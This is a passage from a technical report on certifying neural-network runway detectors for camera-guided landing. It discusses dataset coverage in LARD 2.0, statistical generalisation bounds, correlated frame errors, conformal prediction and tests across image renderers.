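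The team looked for gaps by plotting pairs of parameters, and explained some of them:

| Gap | Explanation or remedy |
|---|---|
| Steep approaches far off to one side | Dangerous to fly |
| Large azimuth angles very close to the runway | Dangerous to fly |
| Sun more than 70 degrees up | Rare, and affects the camera much as it does at 70 degrees |
| Very long, very narrow runways | Few exist |
| Runways wider than 50 metres | Collect more data |
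| Desert surroundings | Collect more data |
| Poor weather | Collect more data |

The explanation about the sun is better than the one about danger. It gives a reason to expect the network to behave the same way in the empty cells as in the neighbouring full ones, and a developer could test it. Danger explains why the team has no images from some positions, but the detector may still need them, because an aircraft whose pilot has just collapsed might well be in one of those positions. The developer must either exclude these positions from the ODD, so that the system gives no guidance there, or fill the cells with synthetic images. EASA allows synthetic images in a test set where appropriate, such as at the limits of what an aircraft can fly, but would ideally have the test set come from real data.

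Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that their data were "not complete enough", as they had expected for a project of moderate size.

### The LARD 2.0 dataset

With computer-generated images, a developer can choose every pose. LARD 2.0, a public dataset from a group of French research institutes and companies including Airbus and Thales, takes this approach. In their description of it, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, define the ODD mainly by geometry. It runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, with a lateral angle of up to 3 degrees on either side. The vertical angle is between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold. Pitch ranges from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up. The limits on yaw and roll tighten as the aircraft gets closer:

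| Distance to threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±24° | ±30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±24° | ±15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±18.5° | ±10° |

The ODD includes only optimal weather because some of the five image sources cannot simulate night or bad weather. The team plans separate image sets for these conditions.

For each runway, a program picks ten random poses in each of the three distance segments, with every value in a range equally likely. That makes 30 images per runway from each source. With about 980 runways, each source should supply roughly 30,000 images.

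Drawing values uniformly favours completeness over representativeness. In the furthest segment, two thirds of the images have a roll of more than 10 degrees, which is far more banking than on an ordinary final approach. The generator can also draw values from a normal distribution or follow recorded flights, so a developer could use it to make a more representative set.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

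We can check how completely LARD 2.0 covers the possible poses by dividing each of the six pose parameters (distance, lateral angle, vertical angle, pitch, yaw and roll) into five intervals, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells per runway. Thirty images of a runway can cover at most 30 of these cells, or 0.2%.

A more lenient measure takes the parameters two at a time. Any pair, such as distance and roll, has 25 cells. One random image misses a given cell with probability 24/25, so the share of cells that 30 images can be expected to reach is

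1 − (24/25)³⁰ ≈ 71%

The same formula gives the other figures in the table below. The last column pools the 29,400 images planned from one source for all 980 runways. The calculation treats the draws as uniform over the whole ODD, which is close to what LARD 2.0 does if the intervals for yaw and roll are fifths of the range allowed at each distance.

| Parameters combined | Cells | Reached by 30 images of one runway | Reached by 29,400 images of all runways |
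|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 21% | 100% |
| 4 | 625 | 5% | 100% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.2% | 85% |

The same sampling plan can therefore score anything from 0.2% to 100%. A regulator cannot tell whether a dataset with "85% coverage" is good without knowing how the developer defined the cells.

The choice should depend on how the detector is likely to fail. Checking pairs of conditions is enough if failures come from two together, such as a steep bank at long distance, but not if they need three. Pooling the runways makes sense if a network that can handle a steep bank at one airport can handle it at another. If the effect of the bank depends on the runway's surroundings, the pooled figure of 85% is misleading and the per-runway figure is more relevant.

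The width of the intervals also matters. With five equal intervals, the nearest runs from 280 to 1,424 metres, and the runway looks about five times as wide from 280 metres as from 1,424. Across the furthest interval, the apparent width changes by only about a quarter. One image therefore represents the nearest interval much less well than the furthest, so a developer should divide short distances more finely.

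One image per cell for every runway would require about 15 million images per source. Bougacha and colleagues report that generating each source's images takes 15 to 40 hours. At the same speed, generating 15 million would take about one to two and a half years on one machine. That is feasible with enough computers, but not by flying an aircraft and labelling the images by hand.

The dataset is also smaller than planned. After quality control, each source had between about 18,000 and 26,000 images. The team discarded images taken from inside a hillside and images with missing or badly degraded runway markings, among others. The losses were therefore not random, and probably fell most heavily on airports near high ground and runways with markings that were hard to see, both of which a real detector would have to handle.

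### Removing cells that do not matter

Some combinations of conditions cannot occur, and a developer should not have to cover them. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a systematic way to remove them. Developers merge parameters that describe similar things, work out which parameters depend on each other, and delete impossible or harmless combinations. They then divide what is left into cells, with narrower intervals where a parameter matters more for safety.

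They tried most of this on a collision-avoidance system. After they set aside two variables, its grid had 192,000 cells. They removed cells in which one aircraft was too far above the other to collide in the time left, such as 1,000 feet above and ten seconds from passing, and cells in which the aircraft were moving apart. That left 76,416 cells, a reduction of 60%.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 3.36% of the original cells. After the reduction, coverage fell to 2.62%, because more than two thirds of the covered cells were removed. The old simulations had therefore mostly explored situations that did not matter. The method's main practical benefit is a list of the missing cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

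For runway images, some reductions are just as safe, such as leaving out a sun directly overhead, which never occurs at a European airport. LARD 2.0's tighter roll limits near the runway, however, exclude a case that can occur, since an aircraft at 1,000 metres can bank by 20 degrees. Leaving that case out restricts the conditions in which the system may be used, and something on board has to enforce that restriction.

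Removing cells only because they are unlikely is more controversial. Stefani and colleagues would allow it only if the certification authority agrees, since strict completeness does not depend on how likely a cell is. They also stress that even full coverage would not prove a system safe. A detector tested on one image in a cell may still fail elsewhere in that cell.

### Conditions without agreed parameters

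All these calculations depend on the parameters capturing what matters. Six numbers describe pose completely, but appearance is much harder to describe. No agreed scale exists for paint wear or for reflections of the sky in wet asphalt. Two angles give the position of a low sun, but the glare also depends on the haze, the runway surface and the lens. EASA accepts that it is impossible to codify every background that could appear in an image. The method of Stefani and colleagues handles only parameters that can be ordered, such as brightness, so it would exclude categories like desert, forest and town.

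A grid of poses does not capture differences in appearance between runways. This is a serious gap, because appearance has a large effect on accuracy. In the Daedalean project, the extractor's median error in locating the threshold was about ten times as large on runways left out of training as on near-copies of the training images.

Developers can calculate some properties of any image directly, including brightness, contrast and sharpness, for which Daedalean's requirements set limits. But images of a wet runway at dawn and a dry one at dusk could have the same brightness and still be very different inputs for a network.

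Alternatively, a trained network can supply the parameters. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images should have similar embeddings. Developers can then look for empty regions among the embeddings. This method needs no labels, which saves a great deal of work.

The evidence that embeddings can reveal gaps in a dataset is weak so far. The MLEAP team tried four kinds of embedding for speech, and none captured meaning. It also tested measures of how evenly a dataset fills a network's feature space. One worked on pictures of handwritten digits but gave no usable result on photographs of aircraft damage. More basically, a network that has never learned to distinguish wet asphalt from dry may give both the same embedding, and then missing wet images will leave no visible gap. Checking the data with a different network would help, but that network will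 also miss some distinctions.

Experts can instead write a list of difficult cases. EASA tells developers to identify edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, and corner cases, where several are at their limits at once. To help organise this work, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) sorts the data that a system can meet in operation into categories and links each category to its effect on the system. The first version of LARD included a hand-picked set of real edge cases.

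Such lists are useful because pilots know about conditions that an algorithm that counts cells would miss, such as the shine of a wet runway at sunset. But the lists contain only what somebody thought of, and few experts would have listed the river with two bridges that Daedalean's system briefly tracked. A developer who has tested 40 difficult cases also can't report what share of all difficult cases that is.

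Data from real flights can reveal cases that nobody thought of. If the aircraft also has satellite navigation, a program can compare the satellite position with the one estimated from the camera images, and save the images for engineers to examine only when the two positions disagree. Flight data also put an upper bound on the estimated frequency of unseen conditions. If a condition has not occurred in 3,000 independent approaches, then with 95% confidence it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000.

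Most of these data become available only after approval, by which time the developer has already had to make the case for safety. A company can collect some earlier by putting cameras on aircraft in ordinary service, without using the detector for guidance. The images would represent those aircraft and their routes, but not necessarily a new customer's airports.

Recording has to continue after approval because runways change. Bougacha and colleagues found that published runway coordinates are often wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport has repainted its markings. EASA wants developers to watch for "model drift", in which operating conditions move away from those in the training data.

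## Statistical bounds on performance at unseen runways

Even a test set that covers the whole ODD contains only a tiny fraction of the images a runway detector will process in service. The developer therefore needs to show how the error on the test images relates to the error in operation. Under EASA's objective LM-04, the developer should do this with a quantitative generalisation bound.

### From measured error to error in operation

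A generalisation bound combines a measured error, a margin and a level of confidence:

P(*E*ₒᵤₜ ≤ *E*ᵢₙ + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *E*ᵢₙ is the average error on the images the developer has, *E*ₒᵤₜ is the average error over everything the system will meet, and ε is the margin. δ is the probability of drawing a set of images so unrepresentative that *E*ₒᵤₜ is larger than the bound allows.

The simplest bounds use test images that played no part in training. Suppose each image counts as either a success or a failure. With *n* independent images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin:

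ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

If a detector misses the runway in 1% of 10,000 test images, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, so the miss rate in operation is at most 2.2%. Four times as many images would halve the margin. The formula does not depend on the network's size or training, so the bound is easy to apply, but, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, it does not explain why the network generalises.

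The formula applies to one finished network. If a developer tries 100 versions on the same test images and keeps the best, that version may have scored well by chance. To allow for this, the developer has to divide δ by 100, which widens the margin in the example from 1.2 to 1.9 points. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that testing several models without careful control can invalidate the guarantee.

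### Why bounds based on complexity are too loose

A developer could avoid labelling a large test set by using the error on the training images as *E*ᵢₙ. Because training fitted the weights to those images, the bound would then have to hold for every network that training could have produced, and the margin would grow with the complexity of that family of networks.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, *d*, is a classical measure of complexity. It is the largest number of images that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithms, the margin is about √(*d*/*n*). Each of the four networks in Daedalean's extractor has about 2.25 million weights, and the project had about 200,000 labelled real images. If *d* is roughly the number of weights, the margin is over 300 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway, so the bound is true but gives no useful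 limit.

The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case. A network with more weights than training images could memorise them all, and the bound must hold even then, although trained networks usually generalise much better. Newer methods use properties of the particular trained network, such as how far engineers can compress it, and give meaningful but weak bounds. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a case from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which such a method guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that scored 65% on validation images.

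The MLEAP project tried several generalisation bounds on its aviation examples. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which runway detectors use. They also warn that some complexity measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on such a measure may do worse on new images. They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

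Balduzzi and colleagues would still calculate complexity bounds as a warning sign of overfitting, but the number LM-04 requires has to come from held-out images.

### How many approaches a low failure rate requires

For rare failures, Hoeffding's margin is too wide to be useful. Even with a million independent images, it is 0.12%, or more than one failure in 1,000. A developer who has seen no failures at all can use a sharper formula. If the detector fails on a proportion *p* of approaches, the probability that *n* independent approaches all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

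*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Daedalean's flight tests for the FAA consisted of 18 approaches and revealed faults. Even if all 18 had been independent and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 15% per approach. The table shows what lower rates would require, assuming 90 seconds per approach.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free approaches | Time on approach |
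|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 | 27 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 86 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,600 years |

In the illustrative hazard table by Durand and colleagues, a detector is allowed to miss a runway once in 10,000 approaches. A well-funded company could test that directly with 30,000 approaches if the detector missed no runways. A single miss would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Retraining the network would, strictly speaking, reset the count to zero, because the earlier approaches tested the old weights.

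A developer who needs to demonstrate a failure rate of one in ten million cannot do so through flight tests and must build the figure from smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

### The assumption of independent draws

All these formulas assume that the test images are drawn independently from operating conditions. This means that the images have the same distribution as those seen in operation, and that the error on one image gives no information about the error on the next.

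The LARD 2.0 images do not meet the first condition because their poses are sampled uniformly and the weather is always good. A bound calculated from them applies only to further images that the same software generates in the same way. Reweighting the results could correct for the poses but not for the complete lack of rain.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because all the images of one runway share its worn paint, its surroundings and any error in its recorded coordinates. Labelling another thousand images of that runway improves the estimate of performance there but adds very little information about other runways. In the extreme case, where a detector succeeds on either all of an airport's images or none of them, the effective sample size is the number of airports.

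Daedalean collected its data at 14 airports. If it had kept all 14 for testing and the detector had worked at every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of airports where the detector fails would still be 19%. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of LARD 2.0's 260 airports for testing, so that no runway appears in both training and test images. If a detector worked at all 130, the limit would fall to 2.3%.

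Even that limit would apply only to airports like those in the dataset. The team started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept those with good satellite images. The limit would therefore not cover small airfields without an Instrument Landing System, where camera guidance would be most useful.

### Daedalean's performance guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues worked through a guarantee for the six outputs of the runway extractor. They first modelled its errors. Some of the uncertainty comes from the image, for example when a distant runway is blurred, and each of the extractor's four networks estimates this directly. The rest comes from gaps in what the networks have learned, and the team estimated this from how much the four disagree. The extractor combines both into one standard deviation for each output.

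The team then divided each error by the standard deviation the extractor predicted for it. If the extractor places the threshold 6 pixels from its true position and predicts a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the normalised error is 1.5. When the predicted uncertainties are correct, normalised errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whether the runway is near or far. The team could therefore pool images from all distances.

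The observed distributions were roughly normal but mostly too narrow, so the extractor tended to overstate its uncertainty. They deviated from the normal curve mainly at the extremes, which is a serious weakness for a safety argument because the rare large errors that could cause an accident lie there.

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then with probability 1 − δ the true mean lies within this distance of the measured mean:

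ε = √2 σ erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*

The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, converts the confidence into a number of standard deviations. For δ = 10⁻⁸ it is 4.05, so the margin is about 5.7σ/√*n*. The team assumed that σ is below 5, which is cautious given the measured values. A similar formula then gave limits on σ itself. They set δ so that the chance of any of the limits being wrong was at most one in ten million. With a million test images, the guarantees are as follows:

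| Output | Measured mean | Guaranteed range of mean | Measured standard deviation | Guaranteed range of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Inclination angle | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.38 to 0.74 |
| Left-right angle | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.46 to 0.79 |
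| Bisector angle | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Threshold | −0.11 | −0.14 to −0.08 | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

The million test images did not exist, so the team measured the means and standard deviations on validation images and assumed, "optimistically" in their own word, that a million test images would give the same values. The project's six validation sets held about 12,000 images in total, which would give a margin on the means of about 0.26 instead of 0.03. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

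The team also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the glide slope estimates up or down. Leaving it out makes the table much less informative about unseen runways, since a detector in service will be used at other runways that its training data represented poorly.

The guarantee also limits errors only relative to the stated uncertainty, which can be wrong at an unfamiliar runway. About 68% of errors should fall within one stated standard deviation. In a check partway through training, 76% of threshold errors fell within that range on real images picked at random for validation, but only 27% did on runways excluded from training. The finished network may have done better, but the check shows that an extractor can be too cautious on average and far too confident at a new airport.

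### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Whatever makes one picture difficult usually makes the next, nearly identical one difficult too. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist using the integrated autocorrelation time:

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρₜ is the correlation between errors *t* frames apart. If errors are independent, every ρ is zero and τ is one frame. Otherwise, *n* frames give about as much information about the average error as *n*/τ independent ones.

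Averaged over the real training approaches, τ ranged from 2.7 seconds for the bisector angle to 3.5 seconds for the vertical position of the vanishing point. At six frames a second, three seconds is 18 frames, so a million frames are equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin of 0.03 on the means grows to 0.12. On one approach to Buochs in Switzerland that the team had held back from training, errors in the inclination angle persisted for 6 seconds.

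These figures understate the problem because the calculation first subtracts the average error over the approach, so an error that stays constant throughout does not count as correlation. A million frames come from about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds, and if each approach has its own constant error, the real sample size is closer to 1,850.

### Combining frames, filters and channels

A landing system acts on more than one image, so its failure rate can be much lower than the network's, but how much lower still has to be established.

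In Daedalean's design, the tracker drops a runway only after the network has missed it in several successive frames. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability of dropping the runway during five minutes of tracking if the network misses it in 10% of frames. The probability is 1.6% if the tracker drops the runway after five successive misses, and about one in six million if it does so after ten.

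The calculation assumes that misses are independent between frames. Suppose they instead come in three-second blocks, for instance when the sun is in the lens, with the same overall rate of 10%. Five minutes contain 100 such blocks, and one block of misses exceeds the ten-frame limit. The probability of losing the runway at least once is then above 99.9%. The three-second figure comes from the extractor's errors, and the detector's misses may behave differently, but the example shows how strongly the result depends on assuming independence. Galibert and colleagues argue that one needs to know how a model's errors are distributed, not only that it is 95% accurate.

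False detections raise the same problem. The tracker accepts a new runway only after several successive detections line up, which random errors almost never do. But a stretch of road that looks like a runway in one frame will still look like one in the next. The false detections in Daedalean's flight tests persisted across frames in this way.

The Kalman filter, which smooths the pose over time, is designed for errors that average zero and are independent between frames. Averaging over 18 frames makes independent errors about four times smaller but does not reduce an error that is the same in every frame. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated a straight and a curved approach, with random errors drawn from the distributions in their guarantee, and found that the filter removed the large outliers in the pose. But they drew a new error for every frame, so the simulation did not test the filter against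 persistent errors. They suggest investigating why the errors are correlated, including the correlation in the analysis, or using a filter designed for correlated errors.

Developers can also add a separate channel, such as satellite navigation, and stop the approach if the two disagree. Suppose each channel gives wrong guidance on one approach in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same approach once in 100 million. About 30,000 approaches are enough to support the one-in-10,000 rate for each channel.

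Suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a wrong runway position in a database that both use. Joint failures then occur about once in a million approaches, which is 100 times as often as if the channels failed independently. To meet a target of one in ten million, the developer would have to show that fewer than one failure in 1,000 has a common cause. Testing cannot easily show this, because counting joint failures directly would again take 30 million approaches. The developer therefore has to argue from the design, using different sensors, different data and separate computers, and analysing everything the channels still share.

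Running several networks on the same image provides weak redundancy, because fog or a dirty lens would affect all of them. Daedalean's four networks also share the same design and training images, and differ only in their random initial weights. Balduzzi and colleagues cite research in which such networks made different mistakes, but they say that a complete assessment would have to study and justify those differences.

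### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a developer leaves the network unchanged and enlarges its output until it contains the right answer often enough. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to the box around the runway. The box matters because the next network sees only what is inside the crop, and pose estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The procedure is as follows:

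1. **Score.** For each side of the box, measure how far the runway extends beyond it. For the left side, the score is the predicted position minus the true one. A positive score means that the box cuts off part of the runway, and a negative score means that there is room to spare.
2. **Calibration set.** Calculate these scores on *n* labelled images that the training did not use. This gives four lists of scores, one for each side.
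3. **Quantile.** Choose an acceptable error level, α, and divide it by four because any of the four sides can fail. In each list, find the score at position (1 − α/4)(*n* + 1), rounded up and counting from the smallest. With α = 0.3 and 999 images, this is the 925th score.
4. **Enlarged box.** On every new image, move each side outwards by its own quantile.

The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. For each side of the box, the score therefore exceeds the 925th calibration score with a probability of at most 7.5%, so the probability that this happens on at least one of the four sides is at most 30%. The argument does not assume normally distributed errors or any limit on the network's complexity.

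Zouzou and colleagues tried this on small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, two widely used object detectors, with images from the first version of LARD. The training set had 11,546 synthetic images, and the test set had 2,315 real and synthetic images. They set α to 0.3 and compared a fixed margin in pixels with a margin proportional to the box's size.

The results use two scores out of 100. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds runways without false detections. It counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. Conformal mAP (C-mAP) also requires the predicted box to contain the entire runway.

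| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7 | 52.7 |

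Both detectors had almost perfect mAP even though nearly all their boxes cut off some of the runway, which is a serious problem. Adding a margin of about ten pixels corrected most of this. All four versions exceeded the 70% target, probably because dividing α equally between the sides of the box is cautious.

A 70% guarantee is far too low for landing guidance, since about one box in four still cut off part of the runway. A developer can choose a smaller α, but the calibration set must contain at least 4/α − 1 images; otherwise the required position lies beyond the end of the list. An error level of one in 10,000 needs about 40,000 independent images, and one in ten million needs about 40 million. Like counting failures, conformal prediction therefore needs very large samples to guarantee very low error rates.

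Daedalean's crop is three times the size of the detected box, which leaves much more room than these margins. Daedalean doesn't state the probability that the crop is large enough, but a developer could use the same calibration scores to calculate how often it is. The guarantee also covers only the position of boxes around runways that the detector has found, so it doesn't limit how often the detector misses a runway or puts a box around a road.

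### Why an average guarantee can fail at night or at one airport

The conformal guarantee is an average over all images like those in the calibration set. Suppose 5% of the images are taken at night, and the enlarged box contains the whole runway in 94% of day images but only 14% of night images. The average is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the system fails on most night images. The same can happen with a single airport that supplies a small share of the images.

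Distance can cause a similar imbalance. A fixed margin of nine pixels is generous for a runway 30 pixels wide but may be too small for one that fills half the image. If the calibration set contains no night images, the guarantee does not apply to night approaches even on average. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the conditions of use.

A developer can calibrate separately for day and night, or for each range of distances. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs its own full calibration set. Calibrating separately for each airport does not work for an unseen airport, which has no calibration images. The developer could instead treat each airport as a single data point and use its worst score for each side of the box. The guarantee would then apply to a new airport drawn from the same population, but with 130 calibration airports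 the lowest possible error level is about 3%.

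## Tests across runways, image sources and lighting

Statistical bounds hold only if the test images have the same distribution as the images in operation. Controlled experiments measure how much worse the detector performs when the distributions differ. The experimenter changes one thing, such as the runway, the software that renders the images or the time of day, and compares the results.

### Why most runway images are synthetic

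Most of these experiments use computer-generated images, because real ones are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues at Airbus and French research institutes had real images from 27 airports, taken from a camera-equipped aircraft. Images from the same airport were so alike that the team trained on only 1,000 of the real images. Acubed began with images from a few landings at Toulouse, a small fraction of them labelled by hand.

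Acubed then turned to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, and matched the simulated camera's resolution, lens and exposure to those of the real one. The simulated aircraft could also fly meandering approaches that test pilots would not be asked to fly, which gave the network more off-course examples.

A simulator also supplies exact labels, since it computes them from the known positions of the runway and the camera. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically, using satellite-derived positions of the aircraft and the runways. With that method, a slightly misaligned camera shifts every box, and a label can mark a runway hidden behind cloud.

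### LARD and BARS

Two early public datasets made such experiments possible outside the companies. *BARS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains 10,256 images from X-Plane, taken at about 40 airports in different weather and at different times of day. The labels outline the runway, the threshold markings and the aiming-point markings. The team removed images in which the runway was too far away to label, so a test on BARS leaves out some of the hardest cases.

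In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated runway images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite pictures. Somebody marks the geographic coordinates of each runway's four corners once, and a program uses the camera's position, orientation and field of view to calculate where the corners fall in each image. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, or about 450 per runway. The team judged that thousands of images per runway would be too similar, while a few dozen would mean marking the corners of many more runways.

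LARD has separate tests for new runways and for a new image source. The first uses rendered images of 79 runways that are not in the training set. The second uses real footage of five runways that the training set contains as rendered images. The original paper had only 103 real images, taken from landing videos on the internet, but the released version of LARD has more than 1,800.

Google does not disclose how it processes the satellite pictures, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this may introduce biases. When all the images come from one renderer, nobody can tell whether a network has learned what runways look like in general or only how they look in Google's images.

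### Five renderers for the same approach

LARD 2.0 renders the same scenes in Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. Bougacha and colleagues store each scenario in one text file, from which all five programs render images. The file contains the image size (1,024 by 1,024 pixels), the field of view (60 degrees) and a list of poses, each with an airport, a runway, a date and a time.

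The same coordinates do not fall on exactly the same spot in every program, because the satellite pictures are imperfectly aligned and the programs use different ground heights. At this image size and field of view, a label that is 3 metres out is wrong by less than half a pixel from 6,000 metres away, but by about 9 pixels from 280 metres. The team therefore measured the runway corners separately for each source:

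1. They placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold, looking straight down.
2. They discarded pictures in which the runway or its threshold markings were not visible.
3. A neural network, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, found the painted stripes at the threshold. The lower corners of its box gave the corners of the runway.
4. A program converted these pixel positions back into latitude and longitude.

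This makes it possible to label over 100,000 images, but the labels now depend on a network too. If that network places corners slightly too far out on worn paint, the training and test labels share the error, and no score on the dataset will reveal it.

The published description gives around 110,000 images, while the counts by source in the team's 2025 conference slides add up to 115,259. The team split the images by airport, so a test runway's surroundings are as new to the network as the runway itself. Some other studies divide their data less strictly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) splits its images at random by runway, so two runways at the same airport could end up in different sets.

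### How LARD 2.0 scores a detector

The score is again mean average precision (mAP), but each box must be positioned more accurately. Overlap is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size can be displaced sideways by up to a third of its width and still count at an overlap threshold of 50%, but only by up to a seventh at 75%. The usual mAP averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

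A 45-metre-wide runway is about seven pixels across at 6,000 metres. If the box around it is equally narrow, shifting the box sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to 75%. The stricter thresholds therefore penalise errors that a person would hardly notice when the runway is distant.

Airports with several runways cause another difficulty. The detector should find a runway only if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, the region of positions and angles in the ODD. A parallel runway may lie just outside the cone and look almost the same. Bougacha and colleagues label such runways "Extended ODD" if no parameter exceeds twice its limit. Their extended score, e-mAP, counts these runways as targets only where doing so helps the detector:

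e-mAP = max over *J* of mAP(*I* ∪ *J*)

Here *I* is the set of runways inside the ODD, and *J* can be any subset of the runways just outside it. The team used this to compare two versions of the YOLOv8 detector, with scores out of 100.

| Runways used as training targets | mAP, inside ODD | mAP, inside and just outside | e-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside ODD | 69.7 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| Inside and just outside | 62.7 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

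The version trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside it, while the other version found 7,808. A developer can therefore choose how well the detector works just outside the ODD. Finding more of these runways is safer if the aircraft drifts off course, but it also means reporting more runways on which the aircraft is not supposed to land.

The first version's e-mAP of 68.8 in the table contradicts the definition. Since *J* can be empty, e-mAP can never be lower than the mAP for runways inside the ODD, which is 69.7 for that version. The program that calculates e-mAP probably does not search all the subsets. The difference is small, but a regulator would want an explanation before accepting the score as evidence.

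At the 50% threshold, the first version scores 96.7 on runways inside the ODD. Every test runway is new to the network, so this is encouraging evidence that a detector can find unfamiliar runways in good weather. The study gives no comparable score for familiar runways, so we don't know how much performance drops on unfamiliar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues found a large drop in the more demanding task of locating the runway threshold.

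### Training on one image source or several

To measure the effect of the renderer, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of a newer detector, YOLOv11, with the same settings. They trained five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and the last on all five sources. They then tested each copy on images from every source. The image counts below come from the conference slides.

| Source | How it draws the scene | Images | Detector trained on this source alone |
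|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | Satellite pictures plus 3D buildings | 22,762 | Best of the five; works well on most other sources |
| ArcGIS | Satellite pictures laid over terrain | 21,863 | Works fairly well on Bing Maps, less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator |
| Bing Maps | Satellite pictures laid over terrain | 18,125 | Works fairly well on ArcGIS, less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator |
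| Flight Simulator | 3D models | 26,959 | Between the best and the worst |
| X-Plane | 3D models | 25,550 | Worst; works well only on X-Plane |

The X-Plane result is the most important one for certification. A developer who trained and tested only on X-Plane would see good scores at airports absent from the training data, and would not know that the network fails on other images of the same runways. Splitting the data by airport does not reveal this failure, because the training and test images share the simulator's textures. The result also weakens any conclusion drawn from BARS alone, since all its images come from X-Plane.

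The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, even compared with detectors trained on four. Part of its advantage may come from having about five times as many training images as a single-source detector. It had also learned the style of every source in the test, whereas no rendered training set contains images from an aircraft's camera.

Leaving one source out of training comes closer to that situation. A detector trained on four sources and tested on the fifth usually scored nearer to the all-source detector than to the single-source ones. In one case, leaving out Google Earth improved the score on Flight Simulator images. Training on varied sources therefore helps with an unfamiliar renderer. But images from the held-out source still resemble the training images more than real camera images do, with their glare, motion blur and lens dirt.

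Bougacha and colleagues also tested a detector trained on all the dataset's image sources and airports, using a real cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, which is not in the dataset. Their slides show the result without a score. The day was sunny, so the video is a demonstration in easy conditions.

### Day and night on one simulated runway

The clearest controlled test of lighting comes from Paul and colleagues at GE, who reported to the FAA on small networks that estimate an aircraft's offset and heading after touchdown. The images come from *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and Chinchali, 2021), which was published for research on autonomous taxiing. They were generated in X-Plane and show a single runway, at Grant County International Airport in the US, from a camera on the wing of a simulated Cessna.

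The networks' developers shrank each image so that they could analyse the networks with formal proof tools. They removed the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the image to greyscale and divided it into 128 blocks. For each block they kept only the average of its 16 brightest pixels, so the network receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They also shifted the pixel values so that every image had the same average brightness.

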